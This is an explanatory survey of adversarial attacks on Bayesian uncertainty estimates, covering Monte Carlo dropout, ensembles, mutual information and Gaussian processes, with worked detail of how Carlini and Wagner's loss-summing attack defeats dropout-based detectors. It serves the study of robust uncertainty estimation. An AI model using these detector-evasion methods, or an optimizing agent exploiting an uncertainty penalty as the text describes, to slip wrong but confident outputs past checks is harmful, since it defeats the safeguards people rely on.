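# Inputs That Defeat Bayesian Uncertainty Estimates

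## Uncertainty estimates and the search for inputs that fool them

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that gives each prediction a number for how uncertain it is. A hospital's classifier can pass a scan to a doctor when the uncertainty is high, and a program that chooses between actions can avoid those whose results its model cannot predict. Bayesian methods calculate uncertainty by measuring how much the prediction varies across models that fit the training data reasonably well. Researchers mostly test these estimates on inputs chosen without regard to the estimate, such as held-out photographs, blurred photographs or pictures from another collection. The estimates are less reliable when a person or an optimizing program searches for inputs on which the model is wrong but the estimated uncertainty is low.

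### From one network to many

A neural network classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and computes one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which users read as probabilities. For example, they read an output of (0.9, 0.1) for "cat" and "dog" as a 90 percent chance of cat. The output depends on the network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, and there may be millions of them. Training produces one setting of the weights, but many other settings would fit the same data about equally well and give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. A single softmax output doesn't show this disagreement.

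Bayesian statistics keeps these alternatives in play. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights w and combines it with the training data D to give the posterior, p(w | D), which is the distribution over weights after seeing the data. The prediction for a new input averages the outputs of all possible networks, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

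Practitioners can compute this integral exactly only for the simplest networks, so they approximate it by averaging over a limited number of networks, which they can get in several ways.

Of the methods for estimating a network's uncertainty, Monte Carlo dropout takes the least work. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step. In Monte Carlo dropout, the practitioner leaves it on at prediction time, passes the same input through the network many times, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. A deep ensemble takes more work because the practitioner has to train several networks separately, commonly five, from different random starting points. The practitioner then uses the disagreement between the networks as the uncertainty estimate.

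Variational inference replaces the true posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, such as one independent bell curve per weight, and draws networks from that. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead uses simulated physics to move through the space of weights, so that over a long enough run it visits each region in proportion to its probability under the true posterior. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) say HMC is practical only up to a few hundred thousand parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

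The choice of method affects what a successful attack proves. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that dropout and the usual variational families stay close to one solution and so tend to understate epistemic uncertainty, while separately trained networks reach different solutions. If an attack fools a dropout network, a defender can blame the approximation, but that explanation is much weaker for a network sampled by HMC.

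### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The standard measure of uncertainty for a classifier is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the classes c. It is zero when one class has probability one. It reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely, which for two classes is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For M networks with outputs p₁ to p_M and average output p̄, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

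H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average of the networks' own entropies. It is used to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and would remain even if the right model were known. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It is used to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the mutual information as how much learning the weights would reduce uncertainty about the label, and points out that it only makes sense if the weights are random. Five separately trained networks are at best a substitute for a distribution over weights.

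Two networks and two classes are enough to see how the parts behave. All values are in nats.

| Outputs of the two networks | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

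In the first row, each network is fairly confident but they disagree, so more than half of the total uncertainty is epistemic. The second row has the same total but no epistemic part, as when both networks have learned that a coin is fair. The third row shows a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg report from earlier work. The networks favour different classes, but the mutual information barely reflects this disagreement because both outputs are diffuse. An attacker wants the result in the last row, where both networks are nearly certain and agree, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether they are right.

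Because expected entropy is never negative, the formula implies that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. An input with almost no total uncertainty therefore has almost no epistemic uncertainty either. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that an attack that pushes the probability of a wrong class towards one also drives predictive entropy, and therefore mutual information, towards zero. A defender gains nothing against such an input by switching from total to epistemic uncertainty.

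The real ceiling is lower still. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, worked out which combinations a finite set of networks can produce at all. Take two networks whose average output is (0.99, 0.01). They differ most, in the sense of mutual information, when one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0.98, 0.02), and that yields only 0.007 nats, an eighth of what the simple bound would allow. For N networks the two parts constrain each other in this way where the expected entropy lies below ln 2 / N, about 0.139 nats for an ensemble of five. (The exact boundary is a theorem for two classes and a conjecture for more.)

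Larger networks give more confident outputs, so more of their outputs fall in this region. In image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, Christensen and colleagues found that the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to roughly a fifth for the largest, and that adding ensemble members raised it again. The larger networks were also better at flagging images of classes they had never seen, so a small epistemic estimate is not necessarily a bad detector.

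Some researchers doubt that mutual information should be called "epistemic". *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the objection that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. The second row of the table, for example, could describe either total ignorance or a fair coin. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove, and argues that part of it can survive any amount of further data from the same source. More training data may therefore not solve the problem, since an attacker can search for inputs unlike any in the training data.

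### Acting on the estimate

Selective prediction is the simplest use of an uncertainty estimate. The system computes an estimate u(x), such as the predictive entropy, then answers if u(x) ≤ τ for a chosen threshold τ and abstains otherwise. If the estimate is useful, lowering τ makes the system abstain more often and raises its accuracy on the inputs it still answers.

Systems that pick an option, instead of labelling one, use an uncertainty penalty. They have a predicted score r(x) for each candidate, and they choose the x that maximizes

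r(x) − λ u(x)

where λ ≥ 0 sets how much caution to apply and u is typically the spread of the scores from an ensemble. The penalty is a threshold in disguise. Suppose x* maximizes the penalized score. Any other candidate with the same uncertainty or less must have a predicted score no higher than that of x*, or it would have won. So x* is also the highest-scoring candidate among those at or below a certain level of uncertainty. Both devices fail in the same place: on an input where u is low and the answer is bad.

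### The search problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually so slightly that a person would not notice, to make a model get it wrong. For an image x with true label y, the attacker looks for a change η that makes the model's loss L (its measure of error) as large as possible, while no colour value moves by more than ε:

maximize L(x + η, y) subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

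Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for these inputs. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows which way to change each colour value to increase the error. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction, returns any value that has changed too much to the nearest allowed value, and repeats, often 40 times or more. The fast gradient sign method, an earlier and weaker attack, takes a single large step. Against a model with random weights, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, because averaging the losses of the individual networks gives a weaker attack.

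Fooling a model that also estimates its uncertainty adds a second condition. If 𝒳 is the set of inputs open to the attacker, the joint problem is to

find x in 𝒳 such that the model's answer is wrong or harmful and u(x) ≤ τ

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, added a term to the attacker's objective that penalises inputs the detector would flag. Against one detector, they first searched for an image that the classifier gets wrong, then started from that image to find one that was misclassified and also escaped detection. Feng and colleagues built a similar two-stage attack, PGD+, which uses 40 steps to make the classifier wrong and 40 more to lower its uncertainty. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) have the attacker choose a target predictive distribution and search for the input that brings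 the model's predictive distribution closest to it. If the target is narrow and centred on a wrong answer, this single objective pushes the model to be both wrong and confident. The method needs only samples from the model's predictive distribution and posterior, so it also applies when the posterior has no closed form.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to target the uncertainty estimate separately. Smith and Gal's argument predicts that an attack on accuracy alone will often lower entropy too, and results on newer models support this. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) attacked CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions, with changes of at most 1/255 per colour value. Three strong attacks each lowered both accuracy and predictive entropy on most of 16 datasets, leaving CLIP more confident on the images it now got wrong than it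 had been on the originals.

The difficulty of the joint problem depends heavily on 𝒳. In most work on images, 𝒳 is a small neighbourhood of a given picture. This makes "wrong" easy to define, since a cat with invisible changes is still a cat, and it limits the damage, since the attacker has to start from a real picture. In other settings the search is unrestricted, so a program that optimizes a language model's replies may produce any text, and an agent that optimizes a learned concept may choose any available course of action. These searches have no original input whose label carries over, so "harmful" has to mean that the predicted score is high while the true value, by some standard outside the model, is low.

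Free search can also reach inputs far from all training data, where a good Bayesian model should be uncertain. Image classifiers provided early evidence that models can be confident on such inputs. Smith and Gal describe "fooling images", meaningless patterns that don't resemble any training picture by any reasonable measure, but that networks assign to a class with low predictive entropy.

### What the attacker knows

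An attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence, and Carlini and Wagner separated three cases. An attacker with zero knowledge attacks only the classifier, unaware of the detector. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the parameters of both and can run PGD, or something stronger, against the two together. An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, attacks that, and relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on another.

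An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. For a Bayesian model, perfect knowledge means that the attacker has access to the posterior but does not know in advance which networks the defender will randomly draw from it.

One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested shows how much the attacker's level of knowledge matters. It was a second network that read the inner layers of the classifier, and it caught 99 percent of images altered by simple attacks, mostly because those attacks were weak. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, the best version they could train caught 81 percent, but it also flagged 28 percent of ordinary images. An attacker with perfect knowledge evaded it completely, with changes that remained invisible. Attacks built against a substitute detector also fooled the real one 84 percent of the time, and 98 percent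 when the attacker accepted somewhat larger changes.

An optimizing program does not quite fit Carlini and Wagner's scheme. It may have no information about how the uncertainty estimate was built, but if it is trained on the penalized score, it gets feedback from the detector on every attempt, thousands or millions of times, which is much more than a zero-knowledge attacker has.

### Why average performance is a poor guide

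An attacker may be able to defeat an uncertainty estimate even if it works on nearly all natural inputs. Suppose that for one natural input in 100,000, the model's answer is wrong and its uncertainty is below the threshold. A test set of 10,000 inputs will then contain no such failure about nine times out of ten, but someone who can try a million inputs at random will almost certainly find one.

A search guided by the gradient is far better than random trial at finding inputs that fool an uncertainty estimate, and it is not limited to natural inputs. Inputs that never occur naturally don't affect an average over natural ones, however badly the model handles them. There are a great many such inputs. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. The usual attack can move each value up or down by as much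 as 8 steps out of 255, so the neighbourhood of a single photograph can contain 17 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits, compared with 10,000 images in the whole test set.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues compared the effects of random noise and an attack called PGD+ on uncertainty estimates. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers used variational inference, and they scored it by its accuracy on the images it answered, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99 percent. It scored 99.4 percent on clean images, and the score did not change when they added random noise to half of them. When they replaced the noise with PGD+, the score fell to 19.9 percent. Rejecting images at random would have given about 50 percent, but the uncertainty estimate led the system to reject the clean images first. The noise and the attack changed the images by about the same amount, so the difference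 in scores came from the direction of the change.

Training against attacks narrows this gap but does not close it. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested a network that had seen attacked images throughout its training. Its error rate on the images it answered, averaged over all levels of abstention, was 3.4 percent for clean images and 23.6 percent under a 100-step PGD attack.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats worst-case robustness and ordinary accuracy as separate measures of progress, because an adversary could often reduce even models with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. Uncertainty estimates can likewise be reliable on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs chosen to fool them. One successful search for such inputs proves that an estimate can fail, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it can't, because a stronger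 search may still succeed. To rule out failure, a defender needs a proof that covers every input in 𝒳, which is hard when 𝒳 is a small neighbourhood of one photograph and harder when it is the space of all texts.

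## Dropout uncertainty as a detector of altered images

In 2017, several groups proposed detecting adversarial examples with Monte Carlo dropout, by rejecting any image on which the outputs varied too much. The method needed no new kind of network and no knowledge of the attack, and it did well in early tests. The same year, Carlini and Wagner found an attack that evaded it, although they had to change the images more than they did for an undefended network.

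### The off-manifold hypothesis

Natural images take up a tiny part of the space of possible images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and almost every combination of them looks like static rather than, say, a handwritten digit. Researchers often picture natural images as a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, inside the larger space. A step along the surface leads to another natural image, such as a 7 with a longer stroke. An adversarial change makes no meaningful difference to the picture, so it should lead away from the surface. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) bases its detector on this idea, known as the off-manifold hypothesis.

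The hypothesis helps a defender only if the model is also uncertain away from the surface. A Bayesian model should be, since networks that agree on the training images can still disagree on unfamiliar ones. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued that training with dropout amounts to a form of variational inference. If they are right, copies of a network with different units switched off are samples from an approximate posterior, and their disagreement should grow with distance from the data.

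Early results on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, seemed to support this. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, attacked small networks with a single gradient step of increasing size. An ordinary network confidently mislabelled digits that a person could still read. The dropout networks also mislabelled them, but their predictive entropy kept rising as the step grew. This attack was a weak test of the uncertainty estimate because it lowered the probability of whichever class the network favoured, with no term that rewarded confidence in a wrong class.

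Li and Gal also tried a targeted attack, which took up to 40 small steps, each raising the probability of the class "0". The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain at the end, and where they did become confident, the image looked like a zero. Li and Gal did not claim that an attacker can make the network confident only by making the image look like the target class. They noted that an attack designed to minimize the size of the change can keep the image near the manifold, and they called for much more research.

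Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, extended the test to four kinds of Bayesian network, including a dropout network. They used the fast gradient sign method to attack the average prediction of 100 sampled networks, and measured uncertainty by predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of sampled networks that did not predict the most common class. All three measures rose as the attack got stronger, and rose in much the same way when Rawat and colleagues added random noise, which suggested that the networks treated attacked images as unfamiliar.

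A further test fitted the theory less well, because images off the manifold did not always produce high uncertainty estimates. Rawat and colleagues fed the networks several kinds of pure noise, which looks nothing like a handwritten digit. All four networks were uncertain about uniformly random pixels. But when the noise had the same average brightness and variation as real MNIST images, the results differed between networks, and one kind of network was highly confident.

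### Feinman's score and threshold

Feinman and colleagues built a working detector and tested it on harder images and stronger attacks. They reasoned that some attacked images would lie far from the natural images of the class the network mistakes them for, so a measure of distance should detect them. Their density estimate compares an image's activations in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class. They used dropout uncertainty to catch other attacked images, which might lie too close to the wrong class for distance to help much.

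They ran each image through the network T = 50 times. If ŷ₁ to ŷ_T are the lists of class probabilities from these passes and ȳ is their average, the uncertainty score is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢ·ŷᵢ − ȳ·ȳ

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is the variance of each class probability across the passes, summed over the classes. If half the passes give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), the score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If every pass gives the same output the score is zero, even when that output is (0.5, 0.5), so the score responds to disagreement and not to noise in the data. The detector flags an image as adversarial if U(x) > τ, for a threshold τ that the defender chooses.

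Feinman and colleagues attacked images that the network had classified correctly and counted how often the uncertainty was higher than for the original image, as the detector requires. The basic iterative method in the table is closely related to PGD, and the saliency map attack changes a few influential pixels by a large amount.

| Attack | MNIST: share with higher uncertainty | CIFAR-10: share with higher uncertainty |
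|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Basic iterative method, stopped at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Basic iterative method, run well past the first wrong label | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Saliency map attack | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, few-pixel version | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Feinman and colleagues concluded that uncertainty typically rises under attack, which is true of most results in the table. The exception is the 4.0 percent for CIFAR-10, where the iterative attack continued after the label had changed. It pushed the images so far into the wrong class that the dropout passes nearly always agreed at least as well as they had on the originals. The attacker only ran more steps of an ordinary attack and did not try to lower the uncertainty.

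The density estimate made up for this failure, since it fell for 98.8 percent of the same images. Feinman and colleagues therefore combined the two measures in a simple statistical model fitted to attacked and unattacked images. They scored this detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The detector reached 92.6 percent on MNIST, 85.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 90.2 percent on photographs of house numbers. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

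### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the dropout detector as one of their ten cases. They used 30 passes per image, after finding that the number made little difference above 20. With a threshold of τ = 0.02 on MNIST, the detector caught 96 percent of the images made by the fast gradient sign method and the saliency map attack, and flagged fewer than 1 percent of ordinary images. This threshold is strict, since the score is already 0.064 if 29 passes are certain of one class and a single pass is certain of another. To stay below 0.02, an attacker needs almost complete agreement between networks that the defender picks at random.

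Their own attack, in its standard form, searches for the smallest change that makes the network choose a target class t. For an original image x it solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the score of class i before the softmax. The loss ℓ measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once the target leads by a margin κ. The constant c balances changing the label against keeping the image close to the original. The attack searches for a good value of c, because the label never changes if c is too small and the image changes more than it needs to if c is too large.

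When an attacker ran this attack without knowing about the detector, the detector caught 75 percent of the images on MNIST and 95 percent on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner were surprised that it did better on the harder dataset, since most of the other defences did worse there. The detector probably catches these images because the attack looks for the smallest change that works, which leaves the image only just inside the wrong class. Switching units off moves the boundary between classes slightly, so some of the passes return a different label. This fits Feinman and colleagues' results, in which uncertainty usually rose if the iterative attack stopped at the first wrong label, but fell on CIFAR-10 if it continued.

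Carlini and Wagner next gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They began with a method that had worked against other defences, which treats "flagged as adversarial" as one more class. With N real classes, the extra class gets the score

(1 + U(x) − τ) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

When U(x) is above the threshold, the extra class's score is larger than every real class's score, so the combined model predicts the extra class. When U(x) is below the threshold, the ordinary prediction stands. An image that the combined model assigns to the target class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so in principle the attacker only has to run the standard attack on the combined model.

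In practice this attack failed, and the detector still caught 60 percent of the images. It failed because the terms of the objective vary by different amounts. The classifier's term uses raw scores, which usually vary by about a factor of ten during the search. The uncertainty U is calculated from probabilities, which can vary by several factors of ten. A value of c that balances the terms at one point in the search is badly wrong at another, so gradient descent rarely finds a solution. Images that would fool the detector did exist, so a defender who had tried only this attack might have wrongly reported that the detector was robust.

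The attack that succeeded does not calculate the uncertainty at all. Carlini and Wagner sampled K dropout networks, kept each one's choice of switched-off units fixed, and added up the standard losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓ_Zⱼ(x′), for j = 1 to K

where Zⱼ gives the raw scores of the j-th fixed network. Suppose the attacker finds an image that all K networks assign to the target class. If K is large enough, a new dropout network that the defender draws will very probably do the same. The passes then agree, the variance is close to zero, and the detector accepts the image. One well-scaled objective meets both conditions of the joint search, because all the networks being wrong in the same way is also what makes the estimate confident.

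Averaging the losses makes sense against this detector, because their sum reaches its minimum only if the image fools every network in the sample. The attack beat the dropout defence 98 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues advise against averaging losses when the attacker only wants the averaged prediction to be wrong.

### What the defence cost the attacker

Carlini and Wagner measured distortion by the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image. On MNIST the average rose from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.68, which they describe as nearing the level that people can perceive. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 3.68 on MNIST is a typical change of 13 percent of the full range in every pixel. A distortion of 1.1 on CIFAR-10, spread over 3,072 values, is a typical change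 of 2 percent.

Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker with limited knowledge. On MNIST, images made for a substitute network fooled the defender's network 90 percent of the time, and 98 percent of the time when the attacker accepted 15 percent more distortion, or 4.23. Lacking access to the defender's network therefore made little difference. Carlini and Wagner saw this as a point in the defence's favour. Because the defender drops units at random, even an attacker with perfect knowledge has to make images that work on unseen networks, which is nearly as hard as attacking a network without access to it. On CIFAR-10, images that transfer to another network need about four times the distortion of images that don't, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase in distortion.

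For this reason they called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken, and named randomization as the most promising direction for further work. They added that a randomized defence might be able to detect adversarial examples if someone found a way to stop attacks from transferring between networks. The praise is relative, because an attacker could still get a wrong and confident answer past the detector nearly every time. Doing so required more distortion, which matters only if someone is looking closely at the images.

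Carlini and Wagner's results also weaken the off-manifold hypothesis. They tested Feinman's density estimate as a separate defence. On CIFAR-10, 80 percent of the images from their standard attack had a higher density score than the originals, so by this measure most of the attacked images looked more natural. Feinman and colleagues had reported the opposite for Carlini and Wagner's attack, with density falling for 92.4 percent of images, but they had used a different network and the version of the attack that changes few pixels. The density of adversarial examples evidently depends on how the attacker makes them. On MNIST the density detector stopped the standard attack, but a version aimed at the detector evaded it with an average distortion of 3.81. After all ten cases, Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

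### Mutual information and confident pockets

In 2018, Smith and Gal still thought that using uncertainty to detect altered images was a sound approach, but that dropout was a poor way to do it. They cited Carlini and Wagner's partial exception for dropout and asked which measure of uncertainty a detector should use and where the dropout estimate goes wrong.

A detector of off-manifold images should flag pictures unlike the training data but accept an ambiguous digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Smith and Gal tested this by blending pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives a double exposure that resembles no real digit. They also used an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Averaging those numbers gives something closer to an ambiguous handwritten digit. Across 3,000 pairs, predictive entropy was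 high for both kinds of blend and did not distinguish them, but mutual information was clearly higher for the double exposures. Smith and Gal therefore recommended mutual information for detecting adversarial examples, even though it cannot exceed predictive entropy.

They also showed that Feinman's variance score approximates mutual information. Mutual information contains terms of the form p ln p. Replacing ln p with p − 1, the first term of its series, turns each of these into p² − p, the parts that are linear in p cancel, and what remains is

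I ≈ Σ_c [ (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ(c)² − p̄(c)² ]

which is U(x). For outputs of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) the two measures agree, at 0.020. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) they are 0.32 and 0.368. They part company when the outputs are nearly certain. For (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.02), mutual information is 0.007 while the variance score is only 0.0002. An attack that makes every pass confident leaves the variance score with even less to work with.

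To see where dropout's uncertainty estimates fail, Smith and Gal trained an autoencoder that compresses each MNIST digit to two numbers, so that every point on a flat map corresponds to an image. They turned each point back into an image, gave it to the dropout network, and shaded the map by the network's uncertainty. The estimates were reasonable near the real digits, but further out the map had holes where the network was very confident even though the images were essentially nonsense. They searched the map and found, for example, a meaningless smudge that the network confidently labelled "2".

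These pockets of confidence count against the second half of the argument for dropout detection. Even if every attacked image lay off the manifold, a dropout network would not be uncertain about all of them, and an attacker could search for the places where it is confident. Smith and Gal attributed the pockets to dropout's tendency to stay close to one solution. When they pooled the passes of several dropout networks trained from different starting points, some of the pockets disappeared. They warned that such a pool is not guaranteed to match the true posterior.

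### The cats-and-dogs experiment and its correction

Smith and Gal then tested detection on a more realistic task, telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. They took a large pretrained image classifier, retrained its final layer with dropout, and ran each image through it 20 times. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from both clean ones and ones with random noise added.

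For the weaker of two attack strengths, they reported these AUCs for the dropout network:

| Attack | Success in changing the label | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 7% | 73% |
| Momentum iterative method | 92% | 5% | 66% |
| Fast gradient method | 56% | 43% | 56% |

The figures of 5 and 7 percent mean that the network almost always had lower predictive entropy on an attacked photograph than on an ordinary one. Only mutual information appeared useful, and Smith and Gal took this as evidence for measuring epistemic uncertainty. They wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, though they did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence. Their figures do not clearly show that dropout makes attacks harder, since the basic iterative method changed the label 76 percent of the time with dropout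 off and 90 percent with it on.

Feng and colleagues examined the code for this experiment in 2024 and found three faults. One was in normalization, the step in which a network rescales its internal values by their mean and spread. A network in use should take the mean and spread from its training, but statistics from the batch of test images affected this step, so the result for one photograph could depend on which others were processed with it. The code also cropped the noisy photographs incorrectly.

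The remaining fault was a double softmax. The network already produced probabilities, and the attack software applied the softmax function to them again. With two classes, this turns a certain prediction of (1, 0) into (0.73, 0.27). The attacker then follows the gradient of a distorted version of the model's error, which weakens the attack. Feng and colleagues found the same mistake in every earlier study whose code they examined.

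Because of the faults, the network accepted the noisy photographs and rejected both the clean and the attacked ones. This can make a detector's score misleading. Suppose half of the ordinary photographs are noisy, and a detector ranks all the noisy ones as safe but cannot tell attacked photographs from clean ones. It will rank an attacked photograph as more suspicious than a noisy one every time and than a clean one half the time, for an AUC of 75 percent. Smith and Gal's best reported AUC for mutual information at this attack strength was 73 percent.

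Feng and colleagues corrected the code, then measured the system's accuracy on the remaining photographs as it rejected more of them. If the detector worked, accuracy would rise, because most of the rejected photographs would be attacked ones. Instead, accuracy stayed flat or fell, even under the weakest attack, which targeted only the label. Detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Under stronger attacks, the detector failed completely. The correction applies to this experiment and does not affect Smith and Gal's mathematical results or their map of confident pockets on MNIST, which both suggest that detection should be difficult.

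The correction and Carlini and Wagner's attack together remove the main evidence that dropout uncertainty can detect attacks on images. The results from Li and Gal and from Rawat and colleagues still describe particular attacks on handwritten digits. Feng and colleagues also attacked their own Bayesian networks, including some sampled by HMC, to test whether a better posterior would help.

### Landmine images in 2025

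Researchers continue to propose dropout uncertainty as a sign of attack. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, applied it to clearing landmines and unexploded ordnance. They trained a classifier on simulated images of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. The classifier had a single dropout layer that switched off a tenth of the units, and they used the variance over 100 passes as the measure of uncertainty.

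Lekhak and colleagues' evidence on attacks comes from one picture of a grenade. The network classified the clean picture correctly with an uncertainty of 0.222. Under PGD, it classified the picture as a landmine, and the uncertainty rose to 2.454, then to 5.614 with a larger change. Under the fast gradient sign method, it classified the picture as a projectile, and the uncertainty rose only to between 0.278 and 0.555, depending on the size of the change. They concluded that the network's uncertainty indicates when its predictions are unreliable.

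An uncertainty threshold would be hard to set. In the same study, the network correctly classified another image, a noisy one from the training set, with an uncertainty of 0.839. Any threshold low enough to catch the fast gradient attacks would also have rejected this correct answer.

The large values under PGD also need careful interpretation. The variance of a probability can never exceed 0.25, so the figure of 5.614 was presumably computed from the raw scores before the softmax, which have no upper limit. If an attack doubles the internal values feeding the last layer, the scores double and their variance under dropout quadruples, even if all 100 passes give the same wrong label with near-certainty. The rise may therefore reflect how much PGD inflated the scores rather than doubt about the label. An attacker who knew this could stop the attack once the label had changed.

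Both attacks were standard ones aimed at the label, not the uncertainty, so the study tests only an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, as the first studies did in 2017. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a detector to show that an attacker who knows about it also fails. Lekhak and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that uncertainty may not rise under every kind of attack. They did not try averaging the loss over fixed dropout networks, an attack that had defeated this type of detector eight years earlier.

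## Gaussian processes and Bayesian regression, where the posterior can be computed

The failures of dropout don't show whether a better posterior would have resisted the same attacks. Researchers can test this on models whose posterior they can compute exactly or nearly exactly, but these models only suit small problems.

### What a Gaussian process computes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The modeller chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs should agree before any data arrive. A common choice is the radial basis function kernel:

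k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

It is close to its maximum, s², for inputs much nearer to each other than the length ℓ, and close to zero for inputs much further apart. In regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior for the function at a new input x* is a bell curve with

mean = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

Here y lists the training outputs, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs (with the noise variance added on the diagonal), and k* holds the kernel values between x* and each training input. Both formulas are exact.

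A Gaussian process classifier for two classes turns the function's value into a probability with an S-shaped curve and averages that probability over the posterior. Class labels are not measurements with Gaussian noise, so the true posterior is not Gaussian. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019) explain that it has no exact formula and that practitioners often approximate it with a Gaussian. The classifier is still a cleaner test than a neural network, because for two classes the approximation at any input concerns a single number, the function's value there, and researchers can check it against HMC. The average also covers every function, so the uncertainty doesn't depend on which networks the defender drew or trained.

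Far from all the training inputs, every entry of k* is close to zero, so the mean returns to zero, the variance to s² and the predicted probability to one half. A Gaussian process with this kernel therefore cannot have the regions of high confidence far from the data that Smith and Gal found in dropout networks. But the variance formula does not contain y, so with the kernel fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. An input close to them gets a low variance even if the prediction there is wrong.

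Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, tested whether attacked inputs would lie far enough from the data to raise the variance. They rejected any input whose mean or variance fell outside the range that covered 95 percent of ordinary test inputs. This detected attacks on spam emails well, except for Carlini and Wagner's. It gave mixed results when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 9s, and worked badly for 3s and 8s and for malware. Most of the altered malware files had not fooled the classifier, but many of the altered 3s and 8s had, and they went undetected. None of the attacks took the variance into account.

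### An attack on confidence and uncertainty together

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the missing condition into the attack. For an input x and a two-class model f, the attacker solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂

subject to confidence(f(x + δ)) > 0.95

and uncertainty(f(x + δ)) ≤ uncertainty(f(x))

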